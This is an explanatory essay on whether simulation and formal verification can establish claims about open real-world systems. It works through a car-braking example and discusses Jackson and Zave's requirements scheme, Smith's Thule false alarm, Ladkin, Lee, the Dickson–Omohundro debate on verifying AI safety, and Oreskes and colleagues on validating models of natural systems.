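# Can simulation verify claims about a world that cannot be fully specified?

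## Specifications, simulators and what it means to verify something

Computer simulation uses a program to imitate how a system behaves over time. Engineers and scientists use it when testing the real system would be slow, dangerous or impossible, and they have simulated car brakes, aircraft, groundwater and the climate. A simulation is based on a model, a simplified description of the system and its surroundings. But people want to rely on claims about the world, and nobody can completely describe a real street or aquifer. Philosophers of science, software engineers and safety engineers have all asked whether simulation can support claims about real behaviour despite this, but they often use the same words in different senses.

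A small case contains most of the problem. A car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, when an obstacle appears 20 m ahead, and the car must stop within those 20 m. Friction between the tyres and the road does the stopping. If the friction coefficient is μ, the road can push back on a car of mass m with a force of at most μmg, where g is 9.81 m/s². Over the stopping distance d that force has to remove the car's kinetic energy, ½mv². So μmgd = ½mv², the mass cancels, and

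d = v²/(2μg).

At μ = 0.7, a reasonable value for dry asphalt, the car needs 14.3 m to stop and has almost 6 m to spare. At μ = 0.1, a value for ice, it needs about 100 m and reaches the obstacle still moving at 12.5 m/s. The car stops in time only if μ is at least 0.5. Anyone can check this arithmetic, and no experiment on a road will overturn it, but it does not determine which μ the road will have on the day.

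### Requirements, models and traces

A requirement is a statement of what should be true in the world, such as "the car stops before the obstacle". A formal specification is a description in a language with exact mathematical meaning, so we can calculate whether a given behaviour fits it. For example, the braking requirement could be formally specified as follows: if the car is at position 0 at time 0, with a speed of at most 14 m/s, then its position stays below 20 m at all later times and its speed falls to zero.

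An environment model is a formal description of the system's surroundings; AI writers often call it a world model. For the brakes it could be as short as "the road is level and μ is at least 0.7". A simulator is a program that executes an environment model together with the system, or with a model of the system. The simplest simulator for the brakes tracks only the car's position and speed. Every simulated millisecond, it lowers the speed by μg × 0.001 s and moves the car forward by the new speed × 0.001 s. The time-stamped record of one run is a trace. In the trace for μ = 0.7, the car starts at 14 m/s, has slowed to 7.1 m/s and travelled 10.6 m after one second, and stops after 2.04 seconds and 14.3 m. A test driver with a data logger can record a trace of the same form on a real road, so the two can be compared directly.

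Some formal specifications describe the world and others prescribe behaviour. "μ is at least 0.7" is a description, so if the road turns out to be icy, it is false and somebody has to correct it. "The controller commands full braking within 0.1 s of the radar signal" is a prescription, so if the controller takes a whole second, somebody has to repair the controller. In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) used the names of two grammatical moods for this distinction, calling descriptions of what is given indicative and descriptions of what people wish to bring about optative. He added that the indicative description has to fit the surroundings as they will be once the machine is running in them, and that a new machine can change traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are very hard to predict.

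A system is open if factors missing from its description can affect it, and closed if none can. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, hold that only purely formal structures, such as proofs in logic and mathematics, can be shown to be closed. The stopping formula is closed in their sense because v, μ and g alone determine d. The car on the road is an open system. If the road drops 5 m in every 100, which the formula has no term for, the stopping distance at μ = 0.7 grows from 14.3 m to about 15.4 m. The difference would do no harm here, but a modeller who had not thought of slopes could not tell that from the formula.

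### Verification and validation

In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished validation from verification with two questions, which the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives as "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification. Verifying the brakes means checking whether the controller issues its command within the 0.1 s that the specification allows, while validating them means checking whether a car that meets this specification is the car people need.

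Other fields define verification and validation differently. In *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, a teaching module for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Collofello (1988) defines verification as comparing the product of each development phase with the requirements from the phase before, and validation as evaluating the software at the end of development. Collofello warns that the terminology is confusing and that authors contradict one another.

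People who build simulation models usually use "validation" to mean comparing the model with the world. The US Department of Energy, in a definition cited by Oreskes and colleagues, called it the determination "that the code or model indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". "Verification" has at least two further uses in their account. Some hydrologists split their measurements in two, tune the model until it reproduces the first part, and say they verify it by comparing it with the second. Numerical modellers use the word for comparing a program's output with an exact mathematical solution. The toy simulator above passes this kind of test because it reproduces the formula's 14.3 m. The agreement is evidence that the program does the calculation correctly, but it gives no information about any real road, because the comparison used no measurements from one. Oreskes and colleagues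 prefer to call this practice bench-marking.

Their own use of "verify" is stricter than any of these. They trace the word to the Latin *verus*, true, and take verifying a model to mean establishing its truth. In that sense, they conclude, nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Engineers who say they have verified a controller usually claim less. Collofello cites the software-testing theorist Howden's view that a program's correctness cannot be proved absolutely, and that a proof can only show that one description of a product is equivalent to another. If the formal specification is wrong, a flawless proof that the program matches it shows that the program has the same error.

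In engineering, verification means showing that a system or model satisfies a formal specification. This is compatible with Oreskes and colleagues' claim that no one can prove a model true of the world. "Validation" can still mean either checking a model against the world or checking a specification against what people want.

### Zave and Jackson's scheme

A scheme from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out what a system should do, takes these checks apart. Jackson developed it with Pamela Zave. By Zave's account, basic issues such as control and the meaning of requirements refinement puzzled the two when they began to work on formal methods for requirements, and they felt that they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood these issues better. They set out the result in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering"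 in 1997, and Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, condensed it three years later. The central relation is

W, S ⊢ R.

W stands for facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does, S for the specification of the machine, and R for the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction alone. (Jackson's paper uses E, for environment, instead of W.) Jackson insists on entailment because an implication, "if W and S hold then R holds", could itself be one more factual claim about the environment that somebody would have to check. Under entailment, W already contains everything anyone needs to know about the environment.

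S may mention only what Jackson calls shared phenomena, the events and states that involve both the machine and its environment, such as the radar signal and the brake command. The road's grip and the gap between bumper and obstacle belong to the environment alone, and R is about that gap. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page with definitions from the 1997 paper, accordingly describes a specification as something a builder can implement directly and a requirement as an expression of the customer's desires.

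For the car, the three parts might read:

- W: the road is level and μ is at least 0.7; the car travels at no more than 14 m/s; obstacles stand still and come into view no nearer than 20 m; the radar signals each one at once; the brakes reach full force as soon as the command arrives and keep it while the command lasts.
- S: whenever the radar signals an obstacle, the controller commands full braking within 0.1 s and holds the command.
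- R: the car stops before the obstacle.

During the 0.1 s the car covers at most 1.4 m, and braking then takes at most 14.3 m. The total of 15.7 m is less than 20 m, so R follows. Without the clause about μ in W, R no longer follows, even though the controller is unchanged.

Jackson gives the example of a lift. When the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, a sensor comes on and the controller switches off the motor. The car then rises another 8 inches, which is a given property of the machinery, and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, close enough for passengers to step out. If wear lets the car coast 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the software still satisfies S.

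Some requirements cannot be satisfied by any S. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger left, so no program can comply until somebody adds equipment. He calls such work environment engineering, as distinct from software development. The icy road is similar. With μ = 0.1 and the car already at 14 m/s, no braking software can stop it in 20 m, so the remedy has to be grit, different tyres or a lower speed limit.

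Under this scheme, if the car hits the obstacle, then W was false or the machine violated S, but the collision alone does not show which. If W is false, the entailment gives no information about R. The car may still stop in time, for instance on a road with μ = 0.6, but the proof does not guarantee it. Contradictory assumptions imply every conclusion, so a proof from W is useful only if W can be true.

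### Three separate questions

If R follows validly from W and S, confidence in a real system depends on the answers to three questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

One question is whether the system meets S. A programming error that delayed the brake command by half a second would violate S, and the car would travel 7 m further before it started to slow. Jackson attributes the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to fairly straightforward programming errors of this kind. Software engineers can look for such errors by inspecting the program and the computer, without knowing anything about roads.

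W, the list of assumptions about the environment, is false on ice. Jackson notes that the hardware can perform correctly and the software can satisfy its specification, yet the results can still be disastrous because the developers misunderstood the environment. Only observing the environment can show whether W is true, and W will omit some relevant facts because it is a finite list about an open system.

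R may not capture what people want. The car may stop 2 m short of every obstacle and still injure its passengers by braking at full force for an empty plastic bag. Part of the problem is that it is unclear what "obstacle" refers to. A formal language cannot by itself link terms to the environment, so Zave and Jackson ask for a designation of each basic term, which is an informal description of what the term denotes there.

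Boehm's two questions cover the first and third of these quite well. Neither clearly covers whether W is true, which helps explain why "validation" came to mean one thing to software engineers and another to modellers. W is the critical part for simulation. A simulator executes W along with the machine, and checking the resulting traces against a formal version of R can expose a controller that brakes late or a mistaken deduction, but W is assumed to be true throughout the run.

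Proof, exhaustive model checking and simulation differ in how many of the model's cases they cover. A proof can cover infinitely many. Since v²/(2μg) increases with v and decreases as μ grows, one line of algebra settles every speed up to 14 m/s and every μ from 0.7 upwards. Model checking, in its basic form, searches every state that a finite model can reach. With speeds from 0 to 14 m/s in steps of 0.1 and friction from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.01, there are 12,831 starting combinations, and the program follows each to its end. Values between the steps need a separate argument. Simulation follows one case per run, so ten thousand successful runs with μ between 0.6 and 0.9 cover ten thousand cases, and any conclusion about the cases in between has to be statistical. Engineers accept this lower coverage because proof and model checking soon become impractical. Collofello notes that most programs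 have too many possible inputs and execution paths for anyone to try them all, and a detailed traffic model has far more states than a braking formula. Simulation can also handle models too complicated for anyone to reason about on paper. In all three methods the cases come from the model. If W restricts μ to 0.7 or more, the algebra, the search and the ten thousand runs can all be free of error without examining the icy road.

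## Why the real world resists complete specification

No finite list of assumptions captures everything about a real road. Nobody in the debate over verification disputes this, but people disagree about how much it matters, partly because "the world cannot be fully specified" has several meanings. A modeller may not know the value of a quantity in the model, may have left out detail on purpose, or may never have thought of a factor that decides the outcome. People behave unpredictably, we cannot predict some physical systems even when we know their equations, and some requirements contain words that nobody has defined precisely. Engineers have routine remedies for a few of these problems but not for others.

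### Smith and the Thule false alarm

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was not particularly high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The United States did not strike back. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen.

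In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a proof that the station's programs were correct would not have prevented the alarm. Smith, who worked on computing and philosophy at Xerox and Stanford, wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war.

Smith's argument starts from how people design computer systems. Before writing a program, they model the part of the world it will deal with, keeping some features and dropping the rest. A traffic light controller, for instance, may detect vehicles by their metal and so miss bicycles, which contain too little iron to trigger the sensors. Smith once saw a slow tractor halfway across a junction when the light for the cross traffic turned green, because the system was designed on the assumption that vehicles move faster. He does not blame designers for leaving things out. Someone who ignored nothing would be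 overwhelmed by detail and unable to act, so all models have to be partial.

A program's actions affect things that its model leaves out. A drug dispenser may calculate a dose from the patient's weight alone, but the drug's effect also depends on any allergies or liver trouble the patient has. Whether the dose is safe therefore depends on how the model relates to the world, and Smith holds that we have no theory of that relation. Model theory, a branch of logic, defines precisely when a description fits a mathematical structure, which logicians call a model, but it does not cover whether the structure resembles anything outside mathematics. Smith places the model between the program and the world. Model theory deals only with the relation between program and model, and so does program verification, which grew out of it.

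On this account, a proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with a specification written in terms of the same model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this relative consistency rather than correctness. He saw no reason to believe that writing a formal specification for the Thule system and proving that the programs met it would have revealed the problem with the moon.

Smith applies the same reasoning to simulation. The US government was then planning a missile defence system, nicknamed Star Wars, with an estimated ten million lines of software or more. Nobody could test it in a real nuclear attack, so the obvious substitute was to simulate one. But a simulation is also based on a model, so Smith concludes that it tests only the left-hand relation. If the Thule designers had built a simulator, they would presumably have left the moon out of that too, and the programs would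 have passed. Smith adds that people usually accept programs because they have worked reliably in use for some time, and that a proof is at best extra insurance.

This objection holds for a simulator that nobody compares with real data. Engineers test the model when they compare a recorded real trace with the simulated one. One of Smith's own examples includes such a check, in which a robot arm reaches for a wheel assembly where its internal model places it, and force sensors then register whether the wheel is there. The objection also doesn't show how inaccurate a given model is, which depends on what the model leaves out.

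### Unknown values and omitted detail

The mildest shortcoming is an unknown value, such as the friction coefficient μ on the day. A proof can often cover a range of values. With a delay of 0.1 s before braking starts, the car stops within 20 m for every μ from 0.54 upwards, so an engineer only needs evidence that μ stays in that range. Control engineers routinely work this way. The computer scientist Edward Lee, in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), notes that one must prove not only that a model of a feedback controller is stable, but also that it stays stable under reasonable variations in the parameters. The method fails when the realistic range is too wide. If the road may be icy, the range starts at 0.1, and for some values in it the car does not stop within 20 m.

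Abstraction drops detail that the modeller knows about. The stopping formula treats the car as a single sliding block and ignores the suspension, the tread pattern and the heating of the brakes. Adding these would not necessarily improve the predictions. Lee gives the example of a collision between rigid objects, in which the material deforms, damps the motion and carries sound waves. Researchers have models of these effects, but the parameters are so uncertain that a much simpler model may predict the result equally well or better.

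Omitting a detail is dangerous when its effect exceeds the safety margin. The margin is enough for a road that drops 5 m in every 100, but if the road drops 20 m in every 100, braking alone takes 20.4 m and the car hits the obstacle. A modeller who knows that the formula has no term for slope can calculate this and restrict the claim to gentle hills.

### Variables and exceptions that nobody listed

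The Thule designers could not do such a calculation for the moon, because they had not thought of it as a source of echoes. Engineers can put a range on a variable such as μ only if it is in the model. Without that range, they cannot check whether the variable's effect fits within the margin.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) write in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that, for a self-driving car in rush-hour city traffic, it may be impossible even to define precisely all the variables a model would have to include. They contrast this with traditional successes of formal verification such as device drivers, the programs through which a computer operates its hardware, where the interface between the system and its surroundings is well defined. Engineers can let the modelled surroundings do anything within stated limits. The model then contains more behaviours than can really occur,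 and a proof that covers all of them also covers the real ones. In traffic, this technique produces too many false reports of errors to be useful. If the other cars in the model may swerve at any moment, the verifier will always find a crash. The technique also covers only the variables that somebody listed, so a model that lets other cars move in any way may still omit oil on the road.

A related difficulty is that rules have exceptions. "If the controller commands full braking, the car slows down" is a good rule, but it fails if the brake fluid has leaked, the car is sliding on a film of water, or a lorry is pushing it from behind. We recognise each exception once someone mentions it, but the list has no natural end. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. His example was a rowing boat, which will take people across a river only if it has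 oars and rowlocks, they are unbroken, they fit each other, and so on.

Smith meets the same difficulty when he imagines ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier. His specification asks for a temperature between 3 and 6 °C, a power consumption of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost under $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. This is too loose, because a cold plastic bag might meet it, as might a machine that throws projectiles when someone opens the door. It is also too strict, because a perfectly good refrigerator will not stay between 3 and 6 °C if a customer puts a running toaster inside or pulls out the plug. People reading a contract fill such gaps with common sense, which Smith said the programs of his day did not have.

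Adding the clause "and nothing else interferes" may make a rule true, but nobody can check a road for everything that might interfere. A modeller can instead estimate how often exceptions occur, but that requires observations of real roads. Unlisted variables and exceptions are therefore the most serious gap in an environment model, because the model contains no information about the gap's size.

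The gap varies a great deal between domains. Smith borrows the term "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd for areas with regular, well-defined objects and relations. He gives warehouse inventories and the flight paths of incoming aircraft as relatively good examples. Engineers can also build part of the world to fit a description, though city streets offer few opportunities to do so. Lee points out that an engineer who uses a model as a design wants the thing to match the model, whereas a scientist wants the model to match the thing. Chip makers have matched circuits to their models so well that the circuits perform the same logical function billions of times per second for years without an error, despite noise and defects in the silicon.

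### Human behaviour

Most systems that matter operate among people, and Smith doubts that anyone can formally specify much about how people act. Designers could try to keep people out of the system, but at Thule human judgement prevented a disaster. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the design relied on human intervention, but the operators did not act as the designers expected.

Hard physical limits on behaviour are easy to state but often too loose to be useful. No pedestrian runs faster than 13 m/s, but at that speed a sprinter could cover about 27 m in the 2.1 s the car needs to react and stop. A car that had to allow for this would brake for everybody on the pavement. The modeller therefore has to predict what pedestrians are likely to do. Seshia and colleagues discuss learning such predictions from data, for instance with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals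 from the choices they make. The accuracy of the predictions depends on which features of behaviour the designers chose to represent and on the quality and amount of the data. The learned model may also go out of date if the new machine changes people's habits, as Jackson warned. Human behaviour is thus a serious problem for any claim that needs a narrow prediction, but less of a problem where a crude limit is enough.

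### Chaos, the continuum and simultaneous collisions

Some limits would remain even if the modeller had listed every variable. In the talk *Fundamental Limits of Cyber-Physical Systems Modeling*, Lee names three that no modelling technique can overcome: chaos, the inability to compute on a continuum, and what he calls the incompleteness of determinism.

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every second, a position measured to the nearest micrometre is uncertain by a metre after 20 seconds, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten seconds. A simulated trace therefore soon departs from the real one, even if the equations are exact. In braking, by contrast, a 1% error in the speed changes the stopping distance by only about 2%. Some long-term claims still hold in chaotic systems. A double pendulum,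 with one rod hanging from the end of another, is chaotic when it swings widely, but conservation of energy guarantees that its centre of mass never rises above its starting height if the pendulum starts at rest.

Differential equations use real numbers and continuous time, but a digital computer stores a limited number of digits and advances in steps. A parameter that is exactly π, for example, is stored with a slight error. Lee therefore regards a simulation as a different model from the equations it approximates. With steps of 0.001 s, the toy brake simulator stops the car 7 mm short of the exact answer. With steps of 0.1 s, it stops the car after 13.6 m instead of 14.3 m, and underestimating the stopping distance is dangerous. Shorter steps usually make such errors negligible.

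Lee's third, less familiar limit concerns deterministic models, which allow exactly one behaviour for given inputs. Newton's laws do not always provide such a model, even for billiard balls. Lee considers three balls on a line, with the middle one at rest and the others approaching from both sides. Suppose the outer balls weigh 1 kg each and move at 1 m/s, the middle one weighs 2 kg, and no energy is lost. The middle ball ends up moving left at 0.37 m/s if the left ball hits it first, and right at the same speed if the right ball does, however short the interval between the two impacts. If the impacts are simultaneous, both outcomes conserve momentum and energy, and the laws do not determine which occurs. Lee suggests letting the model allow either outcome in that case. A simulator that handles collisions one at a time will instead pick an order, and its trace will show one outcome with no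 sign that the other was possible.

Exact ties are rare, so this seldom decides whether a real machine is safe. Near ties are more common, and their outcome depends on a time difference that may be too small to measure. Lee still values deterministic models because any deviation from one counts as a fault, which makes faults easier to define and design for.

### Terms without an agreed formal meaning

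The requirement can be just as hard to formalise as the surroundings. Smith gives an example from mathematics, where one would expect the least trouble. Someone specifies a program that takes a number C and finds A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. If the specification then rules out 1, a program may still satisfy it by returning −1 and −14.

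The word "harm" is much harder to specify. To check a simulated trace for harm, an engineer must replace the word with a condition a program can calculate, such as "the car never touches a person". A car can satisfy this condition and still force a cyclist into a ditch, and a parked car violates it when someone leans on the door. Each revision raises further questions, such as whether a seat belt bruise or a fright counts as harm. Ten thousand simulated runs without contact give no information about injuries the condition doesn't cover.

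Seshia and colleagues think it may be impossible to write a specification for a component that distinguishes humans from other objects in a camera image. They suggest specifying the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This is an improvement, because a simulator stores the positions of its objects and can measure distances without recognising anything. But someone still has to decide what counts as an object, as with "obstacle" in the braking requirement.

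Better measurements would not settle such questions, because answering them requires deciding what people want. Smith adds that it may be unclear whose wishes count. In his example, the people want peace, which the president takes to mean a strong defence and the defence department takes to mean nuclear weapons. Eventually a technician has to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four volts on a particular wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended without doing anything the people wanted.

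### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), finds no argument in Smith's paper for the claim that all abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject. He thinks Smith confuses two ways of leaving things out. A tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is what Ladkin calls a facsimile, and its length and weight differ from those of the real aircraft. A description, however, can omit details without getting anything wrong. "My jacket is red" is true or false whether or not the speaker mentions the size, the buttons or the pockets. Even an idealisation can be accurate within stated limits. Euclidean geometry may not be exactly true of space, but it is correct to three significant digits for a surface of one square metre.

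Ladkin also borrows an argument that George Berkeley used against John Locke's theory of perception. If we had access only to our models, we could never tell whether a model resembled the world. We have to judge that resemblance to build a useful model, so we must have some access to the world itself. We can therefore sometimes describe the world directly in the specification.

For systems with human operators, he recommends a conditional statement: if the operator follows the operator's specification, the system behaves as required. He points out that parts of the flight crew manual for the Airbus A320 already have a formal specification. He admits that ensuring the crew follows it is harder, but he regards that as a separate matter from logical rigour.

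The reply succeeds against the complaint about omitted detail. It also covers unknown values, since "μ is at least 0.7" is true of a road where μ is 0.83. For human behaviour, the reply's logic is right, but whether people will meet the condition remains open. The reply is much weaker against unlisted variables and exceptions. "An echo of this shape arrived at 8.15" can be true though incomplete. But a warning system needs a general rule, such as "every echo of this shape comes from a missile", and an echo of that shape from the moon makes the rule false even though the rule does not mention the moon. Berkeley's argument does not help here either, because we have access to the cases we have observed, but the rule also covers those we have not.

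Simulators are more exposed to this problem than specifications. A specification can leave the slope of the road open, but a simulator has to calculate where the car goes next, and without a term for slope, it moves the car as though the road were level. The simulator is then a facsimile in Ladkin's sense, with a definite and possibly wrong value for something the modeller left out.

Ladkin concedes that for the systems that worried Smith, such as a drug dispenser or a missile warning system, people may be unable to establish precisely whether the system does what its users intend. He calls requirements the logical weak point. Hardware faults are easier to handle, because an engineer can weaken the specification to "either the hardware has failed or the system does what we asked" and then prove that the programs satisfy it. Ladkin knows of no similar technique for a mistaken requirement.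 The systems he says people can prove correct are largely mathematical, such as a program that finds the greatest common divisor of small whole numbers. These systems are counterexamples to the claim that verification can never show that a system does what its users intend, but they don't help us verify claims about roads.

### The dispute over physics

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued against proposals to prove that AI systems will behave safely in the physical world. He wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete symbolic rule sets, and that even if they did, it would be hard for software to obtain sufficiently accurate models and data about initial conditions.

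The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had co-written one of these proposals, replied that we do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Carroll's claim excludes black holes, neutron stars and the early universe, and applies only up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, so brakes, roads and human bodies are well within that limit.

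Both can be right, because Omohundro is talking about the fundamental laws, while Dickson's objection also concerns what is needed to use them. Engineers measure the grip of wet asphalt rather than calculating it from the Standard Model. Dickson pointed to a 2022 simulation that covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Initial conditions must be specified separately, because the laws of physics alone don't determine which bend in the road has ice on it this morning.

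Omohundro answered that a proof does not always require a simulation of every particle. One can use the equation of a weight on a spring to prove that its total energy stays constant, and so limit its motion arbitrarily far into the future. Engineers likewise use tested design rules and tables of material properties to build bridges that last for centuries, and they know the conditions under which the rules hold. These are good examples, but the bridge rules depend on experiments with steel and concrete as well as on fundamental physics. The Thule false alarm involved no unknown physics. Scientists in 1960 knew where the moon was and that it reflects radio waves, but the designers had failed to connect these facts with their warning system. They could have had a complete set of physical laws and still missed the connection.

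### Incomplete and false descriptions

How detailed a description is doesn't determine whether it is true. For example, an engineer might describe a level road on a winter morning in one sentence about its friction coefficient, μ: "μ was at least 0.6 everywhere except under the bridge." This omits the traffic, the buildings and the weather, and gives no value for the stretch under the bridge, but it is true if the measurements behind it were sound. It is also useful, because at μ = 0.6 the car needs at most 18.1 m to react and stop, so the engineer can rely on the brakes everywhere except under the bridge.

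The second description is a simulator that reproduces every kerb and parked car to the nearest centimetre but sets the friction coefficient, μ, to 0.7 everywhere, although there was ice under the bridge. The simulator contains far more information than the sentence, but it is wrong about the one quantity that determines whether the car stops there. A viewer who judged the simulator by its realism would have no reason to suspect the error.

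Adding detail also adds assumptions. If a simulator depends on 100 independent assumptions, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Most of the errors may be harmless, as a misplaced kerb would be in a test of the brakes. More detail improves predictions about stopping when it corrects a false assumption that affects them, such as the value of the friction coefficient μ under the bridge.

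## The argument that models of open systems cannot be verified

The best-known argument against verifying simulations comes from the earth sciences. In the early 1990s the US government was planning to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and scientists were using computer models to predict whether radioactive material would escape. Some of them described their models as verified or validated. In response, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. By 2019 their paper had more than 1,800 citations, according to the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) in *Model Evaluation*.

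Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Verifying a model means demonstrating that it is true, and people can demonstrate truth only in a closed system.
2. Every model of a natural system is open, because it depends on incomplete measurements, on averages over large volumes and on auxiliary assumptions, the extra assumptions that modellers need to apply a theory to a real place.
3. Different models can produce the same output, so data that fit one model also fit others.
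4. Errors inside a model can cancel, so a faulty model can match the data without anyone noticing.
5. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions match the data is a fallacy, which logicians call affirming the consequent.

They conclude that a match can only confirm a model, meaning that it supports the model to some degree but never completely. They expect the same to hold for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

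### Truth in closed and open systems

Oreskes and colleagues illustrate the first step with the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody at home and concludes that the statement was false. The visitor later learns that the speaker's mother had died and that the speaker went out for that reason. Oreskes and colleagues argue that the statement was incomplete rather than false, and that the visitor's check failed because the system was open.

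They also write that if p entails q, the truth of p guarantees the truth of q only in a closed system. This is a logical mistake. "Entails" means that q is true whenever p is, so no outside event can interfere. The death in the family shows that rain never entailed staying home. In a later chapter, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes gives a better account of the difficulty, which is whether p entails q at all. In the scheme W, S ⊢ R, openness is therefore a reason to doubt W, the assumptions about the environment, but not the deduction.

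The first step is also too strict about particular facts. A test driver who measures a stopping distance of 15 m has established that the car stopped within 20 m on that run, even if the road conditions can't be fully specified. The ecologist Edward Rykiel similarly notes in *Testing ecological models* (1996) that engineers can prove something possible by doing it, even if nobody fully understands why it works. But people use simulators to predict runs that nobody has made, and the first step holds for those predictions.

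### Where the openness comes from

A groundwater model needs a value for hydraulic conductivity, a measure of how easily water flows through rock, in every cell of its grid. The cells are metres to kilometres across, but most measurements cover much smaller volumes, and the relation between the two scales is uncertain. More drilling helps only up to a point, because closely spaced holes can change the flow. Oreskes and colleagues remark that one would have to mine out the whole region to know the values perfectly. Measurements also involve assumptions. For example, geochemists often assume that minerals have reached chemical equilibrium with the water around them, although many rocks contain evidence to the contrary.

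Oreskes later sorted the sources of openness into three kinds. Modellers may frame the problem wrongly or leave out an important factor, their equations may describe the real process poorly, or their input values may not represent the system well. Even a card game, a standard example of a closed system, is open in practice because the calculated odds are correct only if nobody cheats.

Auxiliary assumptions make it hard to interpret a failed test. If the Earth moves around the Sun, as Copernicus proposed in the sixteenth century, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift and found none, and many rejected the theory. They had wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for their instruments to detect the shift.

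All of this is hard to dispute, but it does not make an open model a poor one, as Oreskes stresses. A small error in μ is harmless if the safety margin covers it, but nobody can allow for a factor they have not thought of, like the moon at Thule. Adding detail to a model may not help. Oreskes cites a 1973 analysis by O'Neill of models that track radioactive substances through ecosystems. As variables were added, the systematic bias from individual variables fell, but the measurement errors accumulated and the predictions became more uncertain.

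### Different models and cancelling errors

Suppose a tester measures a stopping distance of 21.3 m from 14 m/s. In model A, the brakes respond after 0.5 s and the friction coefficient μ is 0.7. In model B, the brakes respond at once and μ is 0.47, a plausible value for a wet road. Both models give 21.3 m, so we cannot tell from the measurement which is right. Philosophers call this underdetermination. If A is right, B omits the delay and understates the friction, and these two errors cancel at 14 m/s.

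Oreskes and colleagues hold that if two models are empirically equivalent, people can choose between them only on grounds other than evidence, such as simplicity or political preference. That is true of models that make the same predictions about every possible observation, but A and B match only on the one measurement made so far. From 7 m/s, A predicts a stopping distance of 7.1 m and B predicts 5.3 m, so a second test at that speed would separate them. So would the full trace of the first run, because in A the car keeps its speed for half a second before it slows. If two models predicted the same stopping distances in all conditions in which anyone will drive the car, it would not matter for this requirement which was true.

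The difficulty remains when nobody can run the test that would distinguish the models. For example, two models of a waste repository may give the same values for twenty years of measurements but different predictions for the next several thousand years.

Parker points out that a model can be good enough for a predictive purpose because its large errors reliably offset one another. Model B overestimates the stopping distance above 14 m/s, which errs on the safe side, but underestimates it below 14 m/s, which is dangerous. Users who do not know that two errors are cancelling cannot tell where they will stop doing so. Engineers can look for such errors by testing the parts of a model separately, in this case by timing the brakes and measuring the road's grip. Parker notes that some engineers do this rigorously and set the permitted error for each part in advance.

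### From a match to the truth

In a second version of the rain example, the visitor finds the speaker at home, working on the paper, and concludes that it is raining. But it may be a beautiful day, and the speaker may have decided that the paper mattered more. The inference has the form "if p then q; q; therefore p", which is invalid. It is equally invalid to argue that model B is true because it predicts that the car will stop after 21.3 m and the car did.

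This step is correct, but it applies to all empirical science. Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. Their argument therefore gives no special reason to distrust simulators, except that they regard a numerical model as an unusually complex hypothesis. They also accept that matching observations make a model more probable, especially when they are numerous and varied.

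They say that a failed prediction, unlike a match, shows that the model is faulty in some way. But their first rain example suggests that failures need interpretation too, and sometimes the fault lies in the data. Rykiel mentions modellers who re-analysed their model for two months before finding that somebody had misinterpreted the measurements. Matches and failures are both evidence, and either can be strong or weak.

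Oreskes and colleagues therefore recommend describing a model's fit to the data as good, fair or poor, and dropping "verified" and "validated". They consider models useful mainly as guides to further study, for example by showing which measurements are most needed.

### Validation for a stated use

Engineers can accept most of this, because they rarely claim certainty. Rykiel objects that people who call validation impossible have equated it with certain truth. He defines a validated model as one that meets specified performance requirements for its intended use. The modeller must first state the purpose, the criteria and the context, including assumptions about the real system. For the brakes, the modeller might claim that the simulator predicts stopping distances to within 1 m for this car on dry, level asphalt at 7 to 14 m/s. Tests can support that claim, but different tyres or wet roads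 would require new tests. Passing such tests would not show that the model's mechanism is right. Rykiel cites the ecologist Hal Caswell's point that scientists may validate a model as a predictor and refute it as a theory.

Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this reply in their notes. If a model need only be adequate for a purpose, somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. One group at Yucca Mountain took the purpose to be compliance with federal regulations, which does not settle whether the regulations are adequate. They also quote hydrologists who said they would be satisfied with "engineering confidence". They praise the hydrologists' honesty but expect the public to react very differently to that phrase than to "verified".

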